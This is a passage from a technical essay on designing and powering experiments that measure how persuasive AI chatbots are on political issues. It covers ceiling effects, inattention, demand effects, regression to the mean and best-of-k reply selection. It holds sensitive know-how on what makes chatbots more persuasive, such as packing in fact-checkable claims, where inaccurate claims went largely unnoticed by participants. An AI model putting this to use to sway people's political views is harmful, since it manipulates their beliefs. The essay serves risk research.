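instead of $\delta/\sigma$. Information goes with the square, and 0.80² is 0.64. The experiment needs 57% more people to make up for the loss. A line away from the middle is worse. The loss is 51% when only a fifth of people are on one side of it, and 66% when only a tenth are.

A median split loses even more information when participants also reported their attitudes before the experiment, because an earlier answer predicts a yes-or-no outcome less well than it predicts a position on a scale. If the full-scale answers have a correlation of 0.8, the split discards about 61% of the information. Detecting a 1 pp shift then requires around 9,100 people per group instead of 3,500, which cancels nearly all of the reduction in sample size gained from the earlier question.

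Five answer options do much better than two, with a loss of about 11% if a fifth of people choose each one. Rounding on a 0–100 slider hardly matters. Even if everyone rounded to the nearest ten, the added variance would be about 10²/12, or 8, compared with a total variance of 625.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* ranked models differently on the minimum wage when it measured attitudes in two categories instead of on the full five-point scale. Of the four models in the first experiment, Grok 4 was the least persuasive on the full scale, but its effect on the two-category measure was larger than GPT-4.1's (0.127 versus 0.117). Each effect has a standard error of 0.011, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

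Apart from noise, the two measures can also disagree because they count different changes in attitude. A move from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts only on the full scale, while a move from "neutral" to "agree" counts on both. A chatbot that is good at persuading undecided people could therefore score higher than another chatbot on one measure and lower on the other, and both results would be correct.

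Categories are easier for most readers to understand than an average shift in points, which helps when reporting large effects. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. But researchers testing for a small gain between two compute settings should use the full scale as the main outcome and commit to it in advance.

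### People who ignore the messages

Random error in the answers doesn't change the expected gain, but inattention to the chatbot reduces it. If 20% of participants ignore what the chatbot writes, extra compute can't affect them, and a gain of 1 percentage point among the rest becomes 0.8 points overall. The required sample then rises by a factor of 1/0.8², or 56%, from 9,800 to about 15,300 people per group.

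This dilution can be severe in field experiments. Broockman and colleagues describe a canvassing campaign that moves the people it reaches by 5 percentage points but reaches only one in five, so the average effect across everyone it tried to reach is 1 point. Detecting that effect takes about 80,000 survey responses, compared with 3,200 for a 5-point effect.

Asking more questions or adjusting better for earlier attitudes would make the diluted estimate more precise, but it would still be a fifth smaller than the gain among people who read the messages. Researchers who know how many people ignored the messages can recover that gain by dividing the estimate by 0.8. This increases the standard error by the same proportion as the estimate, so power does not change.

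In Jordan and colleagues' surveys, about 1% of Prolific participants failed at least two of six quality checks, compared with about 12% on Lucid, another online panel. These checks don't directly measure attention to a chatbot, and people can pass all of them and still skim a 300-word reply. But the big chatbot experiments recruited through Prolific and required participants to write their own replies, so a 20% rate of inattention is probably too high for them. That rate is more plausible for experiments that use a poorly screened panel or have people passively read a message.

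Screening for attention works best before the conversation starts. Excluding people who fail a later check can bias the comparison, because the chatbots may affect who is still paying attention. If the chatbot wrote longer replies with more compute and these bored the least interested participants, excluding those participants would leave a more interested group in that condition.

### Answers given to please the researcher

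Participants may also guess what result the researchers want and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. It inflates the measured difference between people who talked to a persuasive chatbot and a control group that chatted about dogs, because only the first group was given an opinion to agree with.

Politeness bias affects the comparison between two compute settings less. Suppose that politeness adds 2 pp to everyone's final answer after a persuasive conversation, and that the real effects are 8 pp for the lower-compute setting and 9 pp for the higher-compute one. The experiment measures 10 and 11 pp, so the gain is still 1 pp, although the relative gain appears to be 10% instead of 12.5%.

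The available evidence suggests that demand effects in online surveys are usually small. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and randomly told some of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the treatment effects, and even paying people to answer as expected did not consistently change them. In the replication by Jordan and colleagues, effects mostly got smaller when participants were asked the same question twice, even though repetition should make a study's purpose easier to guess. This fits with small demand effects but isn't conclusive, since participants' wish to look consistent could have hidden a wish to please the researchers.

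None of those experiments involved a long conversation with a persuader, where the pressure to be agreeable may be stronger. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is a more relevant test because agreeing cost participants money, and AI still clearly outperformed professional canvassers. Some of the extra giving could come from a wish to look generous, but it is harder to dismiss as politeness than a change in a slider rating.

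Demand effects would distort the measured gain if they differed between the two settings. Longer reasoning might make the chatbot's aim harder to notice, or might make it argue so hard that its aim became obvious. An experiment could easily check for this by asking participants, after the last attitude question, what they thought the chatbot was trying to do, and comparing the two groups' answers.

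## Participants who already agree and the top of the scale

A scale that stops at 100 can shrink the expected difference between two persuaders, whereas random error leaves it unchanged. If enough participants are near the top, a real difference between low-compute and high-compute settings could look like no difference.

### How a cap shrinks the gain

Suppose that each person has an underlying attitude $\theta$ that could keep rising, and that the survey records

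$$Y = \min(100, \theta).$$

In a hypothetical study, three groups of equal size start at 60, 80 and 95. Persuader A would raise everyone's underlying attitude by 10 points, and persuader B would raise it by 14.

| Starting attitude | Recorded after A | Recorded after B | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| 80 | 90 | 94 | 4 |
| 95 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| *Average: 78.3* | *86.7* | *89.3* | *2.7* |

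The cap lowers A's measured effect from 10 points to 8.3 and B's from 14 to 11, so the true gain of 4 points shrinks to about 2.7. This removes a third of the gain but only about a fifth of each persuader's effect.

If the analysis compares people with the same starting attitude, the required sample is 1.5 times as large. The top group, a third of the participants, all answer 100, so they provide no information about which persuader is better. They also add no noise, so the variance falls by a third. If the variance had stayed the same, the required sample would be larger by a factor of (4/2.67)², or 2.25.

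Real attitudes are more spread out than this. If underlying attitudes follow a bell curve, the measured value of a small gain is about the true gain multiplied by the share of people below 100. The next table shows what happens when researchers measure attitudes only after the conversation.

| Share of answers at 100 | Recorded part of a 1 pp gain | Sample needed if variance stayed the same | Sample needed with the smaller variance |
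|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 pp | 1.23 times | 1.03 times |
| 20% | 0.8 pp | 1.56 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 0.5 pp | 4 times | 1.36 times |
| 80% | 0.2 pp | 25 times | 2.3 times |

When a fifth of the answers are at the maximum, the measured gain is 20% smaller than the true one, but detecting it takes only 8% more people. A moderate ceiling therefore distorts the estimated size of a gain much more than it weakens a test of whether the gain exists. A ceiling can't reduce a large measured gain to zero unless nearly everyone is at the maximum.

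### Why people who agree may move less

The cap in this example comes from the questionnaire. A participant who scores 100 might still become more committed to net zero. A harder question, such as whether she would support the policy if it added £500 a year to her bills, could show that change.

Other people who agree have few doubts left to resolve. Someone may start at 85 because he already knows the main arguments and has one remaining doubt. If neither chatbot resolves it, he stays at about 85 even though the scale has room for 15 more points. His unchanged score accurately shows that neither chatbot persuaded him further, but it is little evidence of how the two would compare at persuading someone less convinced.

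Real resistance to persuasion is different from a ceiling effect. A participant who starts at 20 on a 100-point scale has 80 points of room, so if she moves only three points after talking to either chatbot, the top of the scale didn't limit her movement.

These explanations predict different patterns. If the scale limits gains, many answers will be at exactly 100. If participants who already agree have little left to change, their gains will be small even when their answers are well below 100. If people resist persuasion, gains will also be small among participants who disagree.

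PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a study in which AI-written arguments against participants' own views shifted their attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 pp. Personalised messages and interactive chats did no better than a single generic message. A scale limit can't easily explain this, because the participants had plenty of room to move. They may have resisted the more elaborate techniques, or the techniques may have added too little to detect. A 10% improvement on effects of this size would be only 0.25 to 0.4 pp.

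### Effects by starting attitude

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations moved people by 9.4 percentage points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 15.2. They also estimated the effect a persuader would have using the best available combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation. To do this, they used a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, then measured the actual effect of the 500 with the highest predictions.

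| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp | 6.5 pp | 69% |
| Initial opponents | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp | 10.9 pp | 72% |

In points, the gain was much larger among opponents, as expected with a ceiling, but the relative gains were almost the same (69% and 72%). A hard cap should reduce the relative gain in the full sample, because it lowers the stronger persuader's measured effect more. In the three-group example, B is truly 40% more persuasive than A but appears only 32% more persuasive. The small difference between the relative gains here gives little sign of a cap, although the estimates from 500 conversations are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

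Participants who didn't initially disagree also seem to have increased their agreement. If, for illustration, 40% of participants initially disagreed, the averages imply that the other 60% moved by about 5.5 pp in an average conversation and 9.1 pp with the most persuasive combinations, so they weren't all at the top of the scale already.

The 2026 contest with human persuaders shows a similar pattern when measured in points. AI's lead fell from 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of starting attitude to 3.7 pp at the 75th. It is unclear whether the scale limit could account for all of that drop.

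A rough calculation suggests not. Suppose that, without a cap, human persuaders would move people by 8 points and AI would move them by 16.7, which gives a lead of 8.7 at every starting attitude. Suppose also that individual responses vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 17.6, the figure estimated earlier for this contest. The predicted lead at the 75th percentile then depends on how high that percentile is:

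| Attitude at the 75th percentile | AI's predicted lead with a hard cap |
|---|---|
| 67 | 7.6 pp |
| 77 | 6.3 pp |
| 85 | 4.9 pp |

The first row shows what we would expect if starting attitudes resembled those in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which also averaged three 0–100 questions. Its participants started at 50.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7. Even in the last row, the predicted lead is larger than the observed 3.7 pp. The calculation assumes bell-shaped responses, so the exact numbers are rough. Still, some of the drop probably occurred because people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale.

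AI's lead in the contest was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 pp) than among those who knew less (7.0 pp), which fits this explanation. Of the 14 characteristics that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, only knowledge and starting attitude clearly changed the size of AI's lead after correction for multiple tests. AI persuaded mainly by supplying information, so it may have had less to offer people who already had that information. But knowledgeable people may also hold more extreme views, in which case their starting attitudes would partly explain the smaller lead.

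None of these comparisons proves that a ceiling caused the difference, because the researchers could randomly assign the persuaders but not people's starting attitudes. Opponents and supporters may differ in politics, education and interest in the issue, and any of these could affect how strongly they respond.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean can produce a similar pattern when nobody has been persuaded. Every answer contains some random error, and very high answers are more likely than others to include an upward error. People who gave them therefore tend to give a lower number when they answer again, and people who gave very low answers tend to give a higher one.

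In the second *Science* experiment, the fitted equation for the open models without any training in persuasion was approximately

$$\text{after} = 19.6 + 0.79 \times \text{before}.$$

It predicts a rise of 15.4 points, to 35.4, for someone who starts at 20, but a rise of only 2.8 points, to 82.8, for someone who starts at 80. This looks like strong evidence that supporters are harder to persuade.

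Suppose that control participants average 60 both times, and that a person's distance from that average shrinks by a tenth between the two answers. That is plausible for a scale with a reliability of about 0.9, the figure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. On average, control participants who start at 20 would finish at 24, and those who start at 80 would finish at 78.

| Starting attitude | Rise after persuasion | Change in the control group | Persuasive effect |
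|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +15.4 | +4 | 11.4 |
| 80 | +2.8 | −2 | 4.8 |

The difference between the two starting points shrinks from 12.6 to 6.6 points, so regression to the mean would account for nearly half of the apparent ceiling and leave the rest unexplained.

Some designs produce regression to the mean in almost every participant. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) had a chatbot argue against each participant's initial stance. Participants rated their position from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, with no neutral option. For people who initially supported the topic, the researchers subtracted the initial and final scores from 100, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the chatbot. Everyone therefore started at 0, 20 or 40, at least 60 points below the top of the scale.

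Having the chatbot argue against each participant's first answer avoids the top of the scale, but it can make an undecided participant look persuaded. Suppose she picks 40 or 60 at random each time. Whichever she picks first, her recoded starting score is 40. Her second answer is equally likely to be on either side, so her expected final score is 50. On average, she appears to move ten points towards the chatbot without being persuaded. Her change alone would therefore overstate the chatbot's effect, but comparing two chatbots removes this rise, since it should be the same in both groups.

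People with the same starting answer regress equally whether they then talk to an AI or a human, so regression to the mean can't explain why AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already agreed. Error in the starting answers would, if anything, make that pattern look weaker, because some people who seem to start high actually start lower. If those answers had a reliability of 0.9, the difference in AI's lead between people who start low and people who start high would look about 10% too small.

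The finding that 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting a stance after talking to AI should be interpreted more cautiously, because some who started at 45 would have crossed the midpoint anyway. The comparison with human persuaders is safer because it removes such crossings, and AI still leads by 16.5 percentage points (12.9 to 20.1).

### Evidence against a general ceiling

In the large studies, researchers tried to choose issues that would avoid ceilings. For the 2024 study of single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten issues from earlier research, where average attitudes had been moderate among both Democrats and Republicans. Checking the parties separately matters because a moderate overall average can hide a ceiling. If half of a sample starts at 5 and half at 95, the average is 50, but the half at 95 has almost no room to move up. The check is also useful because this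 sample leaned towards liberals and Democrats, so an issue that liberals strongly support could have put many participants near the top of the scale.

For the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues chose the first ten issues for moderate support, but chose the other 697 mainly for relevance and variety. The best-of-k tests used this larger set, so a ceiling is more plausible in those tests. In the third experiment, average final attitudes ranged from 68 to 75 across the eight persuasion strategies, compared with 62 to 66 for the first ten issues.

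Yet the scale still registered differences at these higher levels. If a ceiling were hiding gains, the information prompt's advantage over the plain one should have been smaller where attitudes were already higher. The opposite happened:

| Set of conversations | Average final attitude with the plain prompt | Extra effect of the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | 63.9 | 1.41 pp |
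| Second experiment | 68.5 | 2.05 pp |
| First experiment, second conversation | 69.2 | 2.65 pp |
| Third experiment | 71.7 | 2.81 pp |

The models also differed between these sets. Many in the first row were small and may have been worse at following the prompt, so the table doesn't show that gains grow as people agree more. An average final attitude of about 72 still left room to measure a gain of nearly 3 pp.

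The most persuasive combinations in the *Science* experiments moved people by 15.9 pp, so a system that moves them by 9 or 10 pp on the same scale hasn't reached a limit set by the questionnaire. The second experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* avoided the problem because its chatbots never argued for a position that the participant already held.

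When many people reach the top of a scale, their answers bunch together and the standard deviation usually falls. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the average rose from 50.1 to 60.7, but the standard deviation also rose, from 25.7 to 27.1. If everyone had moved up by the same amount until they hit 100, the standard deviation would have fallen to roughly 24. People evidently moved by different amounts, which widened the spread more than bunching at the top narrowed it. Some participants may still have reached 100.

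### Checks and corrections

The simplest check is to count the answers at the maximum after the conversation. Counting only the starting answers would miss people who reach 100 while talking to the chatbot. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares at 100 after the cheaper and the costlier setting. If the costlier setting would add the same amount to everyone's underlying attitude, then

$$\frac{\text{recorded gain}}{1-p_A} \;\le\; \text{true gain} \;\le\; \frac{\text{recorded gain}}{1-p_B}.$$

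With 10% of participants at the maximum after A and 12% after B, a recorded gain of 0.80 pp would imply a true gain of 0.89 to 0.91 pp. The correction is small because most participants could still record a higher score.

If a fifth of participants had finished at 100, adjusting for the ceiling would raise the combined best-of-k gain for commercial models from 0.63 to 0.79 pp. The second experiment's estimate would go from −0.08 to −0.10 pp, and the upper end of its 90% interval would rise from 0.73 to 0.91 pp. That would still rule out a gain of 1 pp, unless more than about 27% of participants had finished at the maximum. The small number of participants is therefore a better explanation for this flat result than a ceiling.

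A count of scores at the maximum is less reliable when each score is an average of several questions. Suppose a participant's three answers are 80, 90 and 100, and a chatbot would raise each by 15 points if the scale had no cap. The recorded answers would be 95, 100 and 100, so the average would rise from 90 to 98.3 instead of 105. The cap removes nearly half of the change, but the count would miss this because the average is below 100. Researchers should count answers at the maximum for each question separately. Hackenburg and colleagues released the data behind their 2026 results, so outside researchers can check whether answers in that contest cluster near the maximum.

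Researchers can also compare gains among people who started at different points on the scale. A hard cap should leave the gain roughly constant over most of the scale and reduce it only near the top. A steady decline that begins well below the top suggests another cause. Using people who started low to estimate what people who started high would have gained without the cap assumes that the two groups respond alike, which is often doubtful. Like any test of an interaction, this comparison needs a large sample.

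Censored regression makes a similar assumption more formally. It treats an answer of 100 as "100 or more". If $m_i$ is the underlying attitude that the model predicts for person $i$ and $s$ is the spread around that prediction, each answer contributes

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{Y_i-m_i}{s}\right) \text{ if } Y_i<100, \qquad 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{100-m_i}{s}\right) \text{ if } Y_i=100.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of a standard bell curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The program multiplies these contributions together and finds the gain that makes the recorded answers most likely.

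In the three-group example, this method could recover the true gain of 4 points, but only by assuming that people who started at 95 gained as much as everyone else, because they answered 100 with either persuader. If they had nothing left to change, the correct average gain would be 2.7, and the estimate of 4 would be too high. The method also assumes bell-shaped errors with the same spread for everyone. It is better to report its estimate alongside the ordinary difference than in place of it.

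Ordinal models make fewer assumptions about the scale. They use only the order of the answers, so a move from 80 to 100 needn't mean the same as a move from 40 to 60. A common version estimates the odds of answering above each threshold $k$:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_i>k)}{P(Y_i\le k)} = c_k + b\cdot\text{before}_i + g\,T_i$$

$T_i$ is 1 for the setting with more inference compute and 0 for the setting with less, $c_k$ is a separate constant for each threshold, and $g$ is the gain. This model suits a scale with a few positions, such as the six in *The persuasive power of large language models*. Researchers can group answers from a 0–100 slider into bands.

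The model assumes that $g$ is the same at every threshold. Researchers can test this by estimating it separately at, say, 40 and 80. A chatbot that mainly wins over undecided people might have a large gain at the lower threshold and almost none at the higher one, so a single estimate would be inaccurate for both. If everyone in a group chooses the top answer after both persuaders, researchers can't tell from that group which persuader was better, whatever model they use, because the scale recorded no difference.

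### Points and log-odds

A persuader's gain can shrink in points even when it stays the same on another reasonable scale, such as log-odds, which the ordinal model uses. If 80% of people support a policy, the odds of support are 80 to 20, or 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

Suppose that persuader A adds 0.4 to the log-odds of support and persuader B adds 0.6, whatever the starting level.

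| Initial support | Support after A | Support after B | Gain in log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 64.6% | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 85.6% | 87.9% | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

B's advantage is constant in log-odds, but in points it is almost eight times as large in the first row as in the last. This happens even though nobody's answer has been cut off at a maximum, because the gain in points is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the gain in log-odds, where $p$ is the share of supporters. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when support is near 50%.

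This could explain much of the pattern in the 2026 contest. Suppose the 25th and 75th percentiles of starting attitude were 43 and 77, and that each score worked like a percentage of support. If human persuaders raised the lower score by 8 points and AI raised it by 16.7, the same shifts in log-odds would give AI a lead of about 4.5 pp at the higher score. The observed lead was 3.7 pp. The comparison is rough because an attitude score isn't a percentage of supporters, but 4.5 pp is closer to the observed lead than the 6.3 pp that the hard cap predicted for the same 75th percentile.

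The right scale depends on the question. A campaign that wants to know how many supporters it would gain by paying for more inference compute should use percentage points, because a small percentage-point gain among people who already agree adds few supporters, even if it is large in log-odds. A researcher who wants to know whether extra compute improves a chatbot's arguments might prefer log-odds, especially when comparing issues with very different levels of support. Researchers should choose the main scale before seeing the results, since a gain that varies with starting attitude on one scale may be constant on the other.

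## Limits in the task and the persuader that block a gain

Extra inference compute can make a chatbot more persuasive only if it changes what the participant reads. A chatbot might reason at length about her doubts over net zero and compare several arguments. But if it must answer in 200 words, follow an assigned strategy and stop after a few turns, little of that reasoning may affect what she reads. The experiment would then show no gain from the extra compute, even if she still had room to move up the scale.

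### Short messages and basic competence

In the 2024 study of single messages, every prompt asked for about 200 words. To find out why larger models did better in this format, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, addressing the assigned issue, and arguing for the assigned side.

Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the two leading ones, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, already had the maximum score. None of the other features tested, including message length, readability and emotional language, significantly predicted persuasiveness. Adjusting for task completion shrank the association between model size and persuasiveness towards zero, and it was no longer significant.

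This could produce a plateau. Suppose that a coherent, on-topic message moves readers by 7 percentage points (pp) and a failed one doesn't move them at all. A small model that fails 30% of the time has an average effect of 4.9 pp, and a larger one that fails 10% of the time has an average effect of 6.3 pp. A model that never fails reaches 7 pp, and extra size or reasoning can't improve its success rate.

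Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that model size seemed to increase persuasiveness only as far as it improved task completion. The published version more cautiously calls task completion a "potential mediator", meaning a step through which size might have its effect. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. They also couldn't randomly assign model size or task completion, so an unmeasured quality that improves with size could be the real cause. They advise readers to treat the inference with caution.

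The adjustment is also hard to interpret because model size and task completion rise together. If their correlation across models were 0.8, adjusting for one would increase the standard error of the other's coefficient by about two thirds, other things being equal, so a real association could easily become statistically nonsignificant. The task completion score also has a ceiling, since a dull argument and a brilliant one both get 3. The leading models' scores show that they had mastered the basics, but not that they had no room left to improve. Hackenburg and colleagues think that larger models may have persuasive abilities that a 200-word message didn't bring out.

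### The number of claims

A conversation gives a model more space, which the most persuasive models filled with information. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density as the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The gain mentioned earlier, 0.30 pp per extra claim, has an interval of 0.23 to 0.38.

That estimate compares randomly assigned strategy prompts, so it doesn't simply reflect keen participants drawing more claims out of the chatbot. But a prompt that asks for evidence also changes a reply's tone and structure, so the claims may not have caused the whole gain. Across all the randomized conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect between conditions. Among commercial models it accounted for 75%.

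The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. If each extra claim added 0.30 percentage points, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which those combinations beat the average.

Best-of-k selection seems to have worked mostly by means other than adding claims. In the third experiment, it added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models and 0.32 for the commercial models. At the same rate of about 0.3 pp per claim, these would explain only 0.35 pp of the open models' 2.32 pp gain and 0.10 pp of the commercial models' 0.80 pp gain. Even if each claim had twice that effect, most of both gains would remain unexplained. Selection probably found replies that were better in some other respect, which suggests that inference compute can help without adding more facts.

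### Short replies at human speed

In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested how much the format matters by restricting one group of AI persuaders to roughly the message length and writing speed of elite debaters. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers recalculated each model's target every day. For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations would get a target of 45 for the rest, to bring its final average to 51.

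The restriction cut replies to about 55 words and claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The persuasive effect fell by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5). Conversations lasted 6.4 turns instead of 6.5, so early exits don't explain the smaller effect. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the chatbot understood them fell by little more than half as much.

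Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from each. During a wait of a minute and a half, a participant might think of objections or lose interest.

If the whole drop came from the 25 missing claims, each was worth about 0.17 pp, well below the 2025 estimate of 0.30. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Across 13 human and AI conditions in the 2026 contest, the logarithm of the number of claims predicted persuasive effects closely, with an R² of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect fit). A logarithmic curve through the restricted and unrestricted AI gives

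$$\text{difference in effect} \approx \frac{4.2}{\ln(37/12)}\,\ln\frac{\text{claims}_2}{\text{claims}_1} \approx 3.7\,\ln\frac{\text{claims}_2}{\text{claims}_1}.$$

On this curve, doubling the number of claims adds about 2.6 percentage points (pp). A 13th claim adds 0.30 pp, but a 38th adds only 0.10 pp. These values are probably too high if the delay caused part of the drop.

When length is fixed, extra reasoning can help by fitting more claims into the same space or by choosing better ones. The restricted AI was already fitting in more claims, at about 3.4 per 100 words compared with 1.9 for the unrestricted AI. Longer reasoning might compress the text further, but there is a limit to how many facts fit in a 55-word reply.

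Whether choosing better claims would help depends on why claims persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave three explanations open. Each claim might add a little persuasion, in which case a fixed length limits the gain from reasoning. A long list might instead work because it is more likely to include the one argument that a particular participant finds convincing. Reasoning could then be very useful, because the chatbot could work out which argument that is and open with it. Or participants might treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and careful selection would then gain little.

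The coached debaters' results hint that a persuader can make up for having fewer claims. They were as persuasive as the restricted AI (difference 0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6), although they made only about 4.6 claims per conversation and had fewer turns. Something else in their messages evidently compensated, but the experiment doesn't show what it was or whether a model could achieve the same by reasoning for longer.

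Using the extra compute to check facts may do little for persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effects less well than the total number of claims did (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). Participants also seldom seemed to notice errors, as the share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A chatbot that reasoned for longer and removed its false claims would be more honest but might be no more persuasive, and it could be less persuasive if it didn't replace those claims.

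### Fixed strategies and few turns

Most of the strategy prompts in the *Science* experiments told the model to keep to one approach throughout the conversation, while still responding to what the participant said. Hackenburg and colleagues' storytelling prompt, for instance, made personal narrative the model's main tool. If the model inferred that a participant mostly wanted figures on energy bills, it could include some in a story, but it couldn't switch approaches.

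One prompt, called "mega", described the other strategies and let the model use any of them or none. The information prompt beat the plain prompt by 2.29 pp, and no other prompt, including mega, beat the plain prompt by more than 1.37 pp. Models that could choose their own strategy therefore did at least 0.9 pp worse than models told to use the best one, which suggests that fixed strategies weren't holding the models back. The models evidently weren't very good at choosing. Extra reasoning might improve that, but an experiment that assigns the strategy in advance would miss the improvement.

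The number of turns also limits planning. In the second and third experiments, participants sent between five and six messages on average, which leaves little time to draw out someone's objections and answer them one by one. Best-of-k selection made some conversations even shorter. People who talked to the small Llama model sent 4.8 messages with selection and 5.4 without it, yet selection still made that model about 3 percentage points more persuasive.

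### How much more drafts can add

The formula given earlier for best-of-k selection implies that adding drafts soon brings very little, even if listeners have no limit at all. It multiplies $r$, the correlation between the reward model's scores and real persuasiveness, by $\sigma$, the spread between drafts, and $m_k$, the expected highest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. The top-scored draft should score $m_k$ standard deviations above average. But a draft that scores $s$ standard deviations above average is, on average, only $r \cdot s$ standard deviations more persuasive than average, so the expected gain over a random draft is

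$$\sigma \cdot r \cdot E[\max(s_1,\dots,s_k)] = r\,\sigma\,m_k.$$

With 20 drafts, $m_k$ is 1.87 and the commercial models gained 0.80 pp, so $r\sigma$ is about 0.43 pp. The predictions for other numbers of drafts keep that value fixed. The last column uses the adjusted standard deviation of 16 pp.

| Change in drafts per reply | $m_k$ after the change | Total gain over one draft | Gain from this change | People per group to detect it |
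|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1.16 | 0.50 pp | 0.50 pp | 16,000 |
| 5 to 10 | 1.54 | 0.66 pp | 0.16 pp | 155,000 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.87 | 0.80 pp | 0.14 pp | 203,000 |
| 20 to 40 | 2.16 | 0.93 pp | 0.13 pp | 255,000 |
| 40 to 80 | 2.43 | 1.04 pp | 0.11 pp | 310,000 |

Going from 20 drafts to 40 doubles the drafting compute and adds about 0.13 percentage points. Detecting that gain would take about 255,000 people per group. At £2.80 per conversation, paying them for their conversation time alone would cost roughly £1.4 million. Any affordable experiment would almost certainly fail to detect the gain.

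A better scorer would help much more than extra drafts. Doubling the gain to 1.6 pp would take about 6,000 drafts per reply with the current scorer, but only 20 if $r$ doubled. The experiments didn't measure $r$ and $\sigma$ separately, but the 2024 study gives a rough idea of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were 3.42 pp, as it was for single messages, $r$ would be about 0.13, and if $\sigma$ were 2 pp, $r$ would be 0.21. A perfect scorer choosing among 20 drafts would then gain 6.4 or 3.7 pp, respectively. These figures are only illustrative because one reply in a conversation probably matters less than a whole message.

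Drafts of the same reply respond to the same person and follow the same strategy, so they have many strengths and weaknesses in common. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance in persuasiveness is common to all the drafts, selecting among them can use only $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ of the total standard deviation. When $\rho$ is 75%, selection gains half as much as it would if the drafts had no variance in common.

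For the open models, $r\sigma$ is 2.32/1.63, or about 1.4 pp, more than three times the figure for the commercial models. This fits the researchers' suggestion that commercial models write more uniform replies, although the reward model may also have been worse at ranking those replies. Changing the sampling settings, which control how often a model picks less likely words, could make drafts more varied. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested studying how such settings affect persuasiveness in future research.

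The calculation treats each conversation as having a single selection step, but the reward model selected a reply after each participant message, about 5.7 times per conversation in the third experiment. If those selections contribute equally and their effects add up, each adds about 0.14 pp. The prediction for 40 drafts stays the same, because the number of selections multiplies every row of the table by the same factor. It would change if the selections affected one another, for example if a strong early reply made a later one redundant.

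The table also assumes a bell curve. If there is a best possible reply and 20 drafts already come close to it, further drafts will add less than the table shows. If a model occasionally writes something exceptional, further drafts could add more. The correlation $r$ may also fall as $k$ rises, because a larger set of drafts is more likely to contain one that the scorer badly overrates. The 0.80 pp estimate is uncertain too. If the true gain from 20 drafts is 0.40 pp, going to 40 adds only 0.06 pp, and detecting that addition takes four times as many people as it would if the gain were 0.80 pp.

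### Saturated listeners or a restricted persuader

The best evidence for a real plateau is that each extra claim adds less than the one before. An unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation in the 2026 contest, which takes eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Doubling the number of claims at the same density would add another eight minutes of reading, and few people would read that much about net zero outside a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most. The theories of psychological limits mentioned earlier would also predict a plateau.

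A plateau could also explain why customised and interactive messages did not clearly beat a generic one in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). In the much larger *Science* experiments, however, a conversation moved people about 3 percentage points further than a 200-word message from the same model.

After five to ten months, 14% of AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. Opinions formed with little thought tend not to last, so if AI had merely overwhelmed people with information, its effect might have faded unusually fast. Both figures are imprecise, but they give no sign that AI's effect was more superficial than the human persuaders'.

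The evidence for a restricted persuader is that people moved further when other things about the chatbot changed. In the second *Science* experiment, best-of-k selection added nothing measurable to the commercial models. But GPT-4.5 moved people by 11.4 pp, compared with 8.6 pp for GPT-4o, and the information prompt added about 2 pp. GPT-4o's listeners therefore hadn't reached their limit, so saturation can't explain why selection didn't help it. Similar drafts, a weak scorer and a small sample are all better explanations.

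A clearer answer would come from randomly varying both the compute setting and the length limit, and including a change that is already known to increase persuasion, such as the information prompt. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Gain from compute, short replies | Gain from compute, long replies | Gain from the known improvement, long replies |
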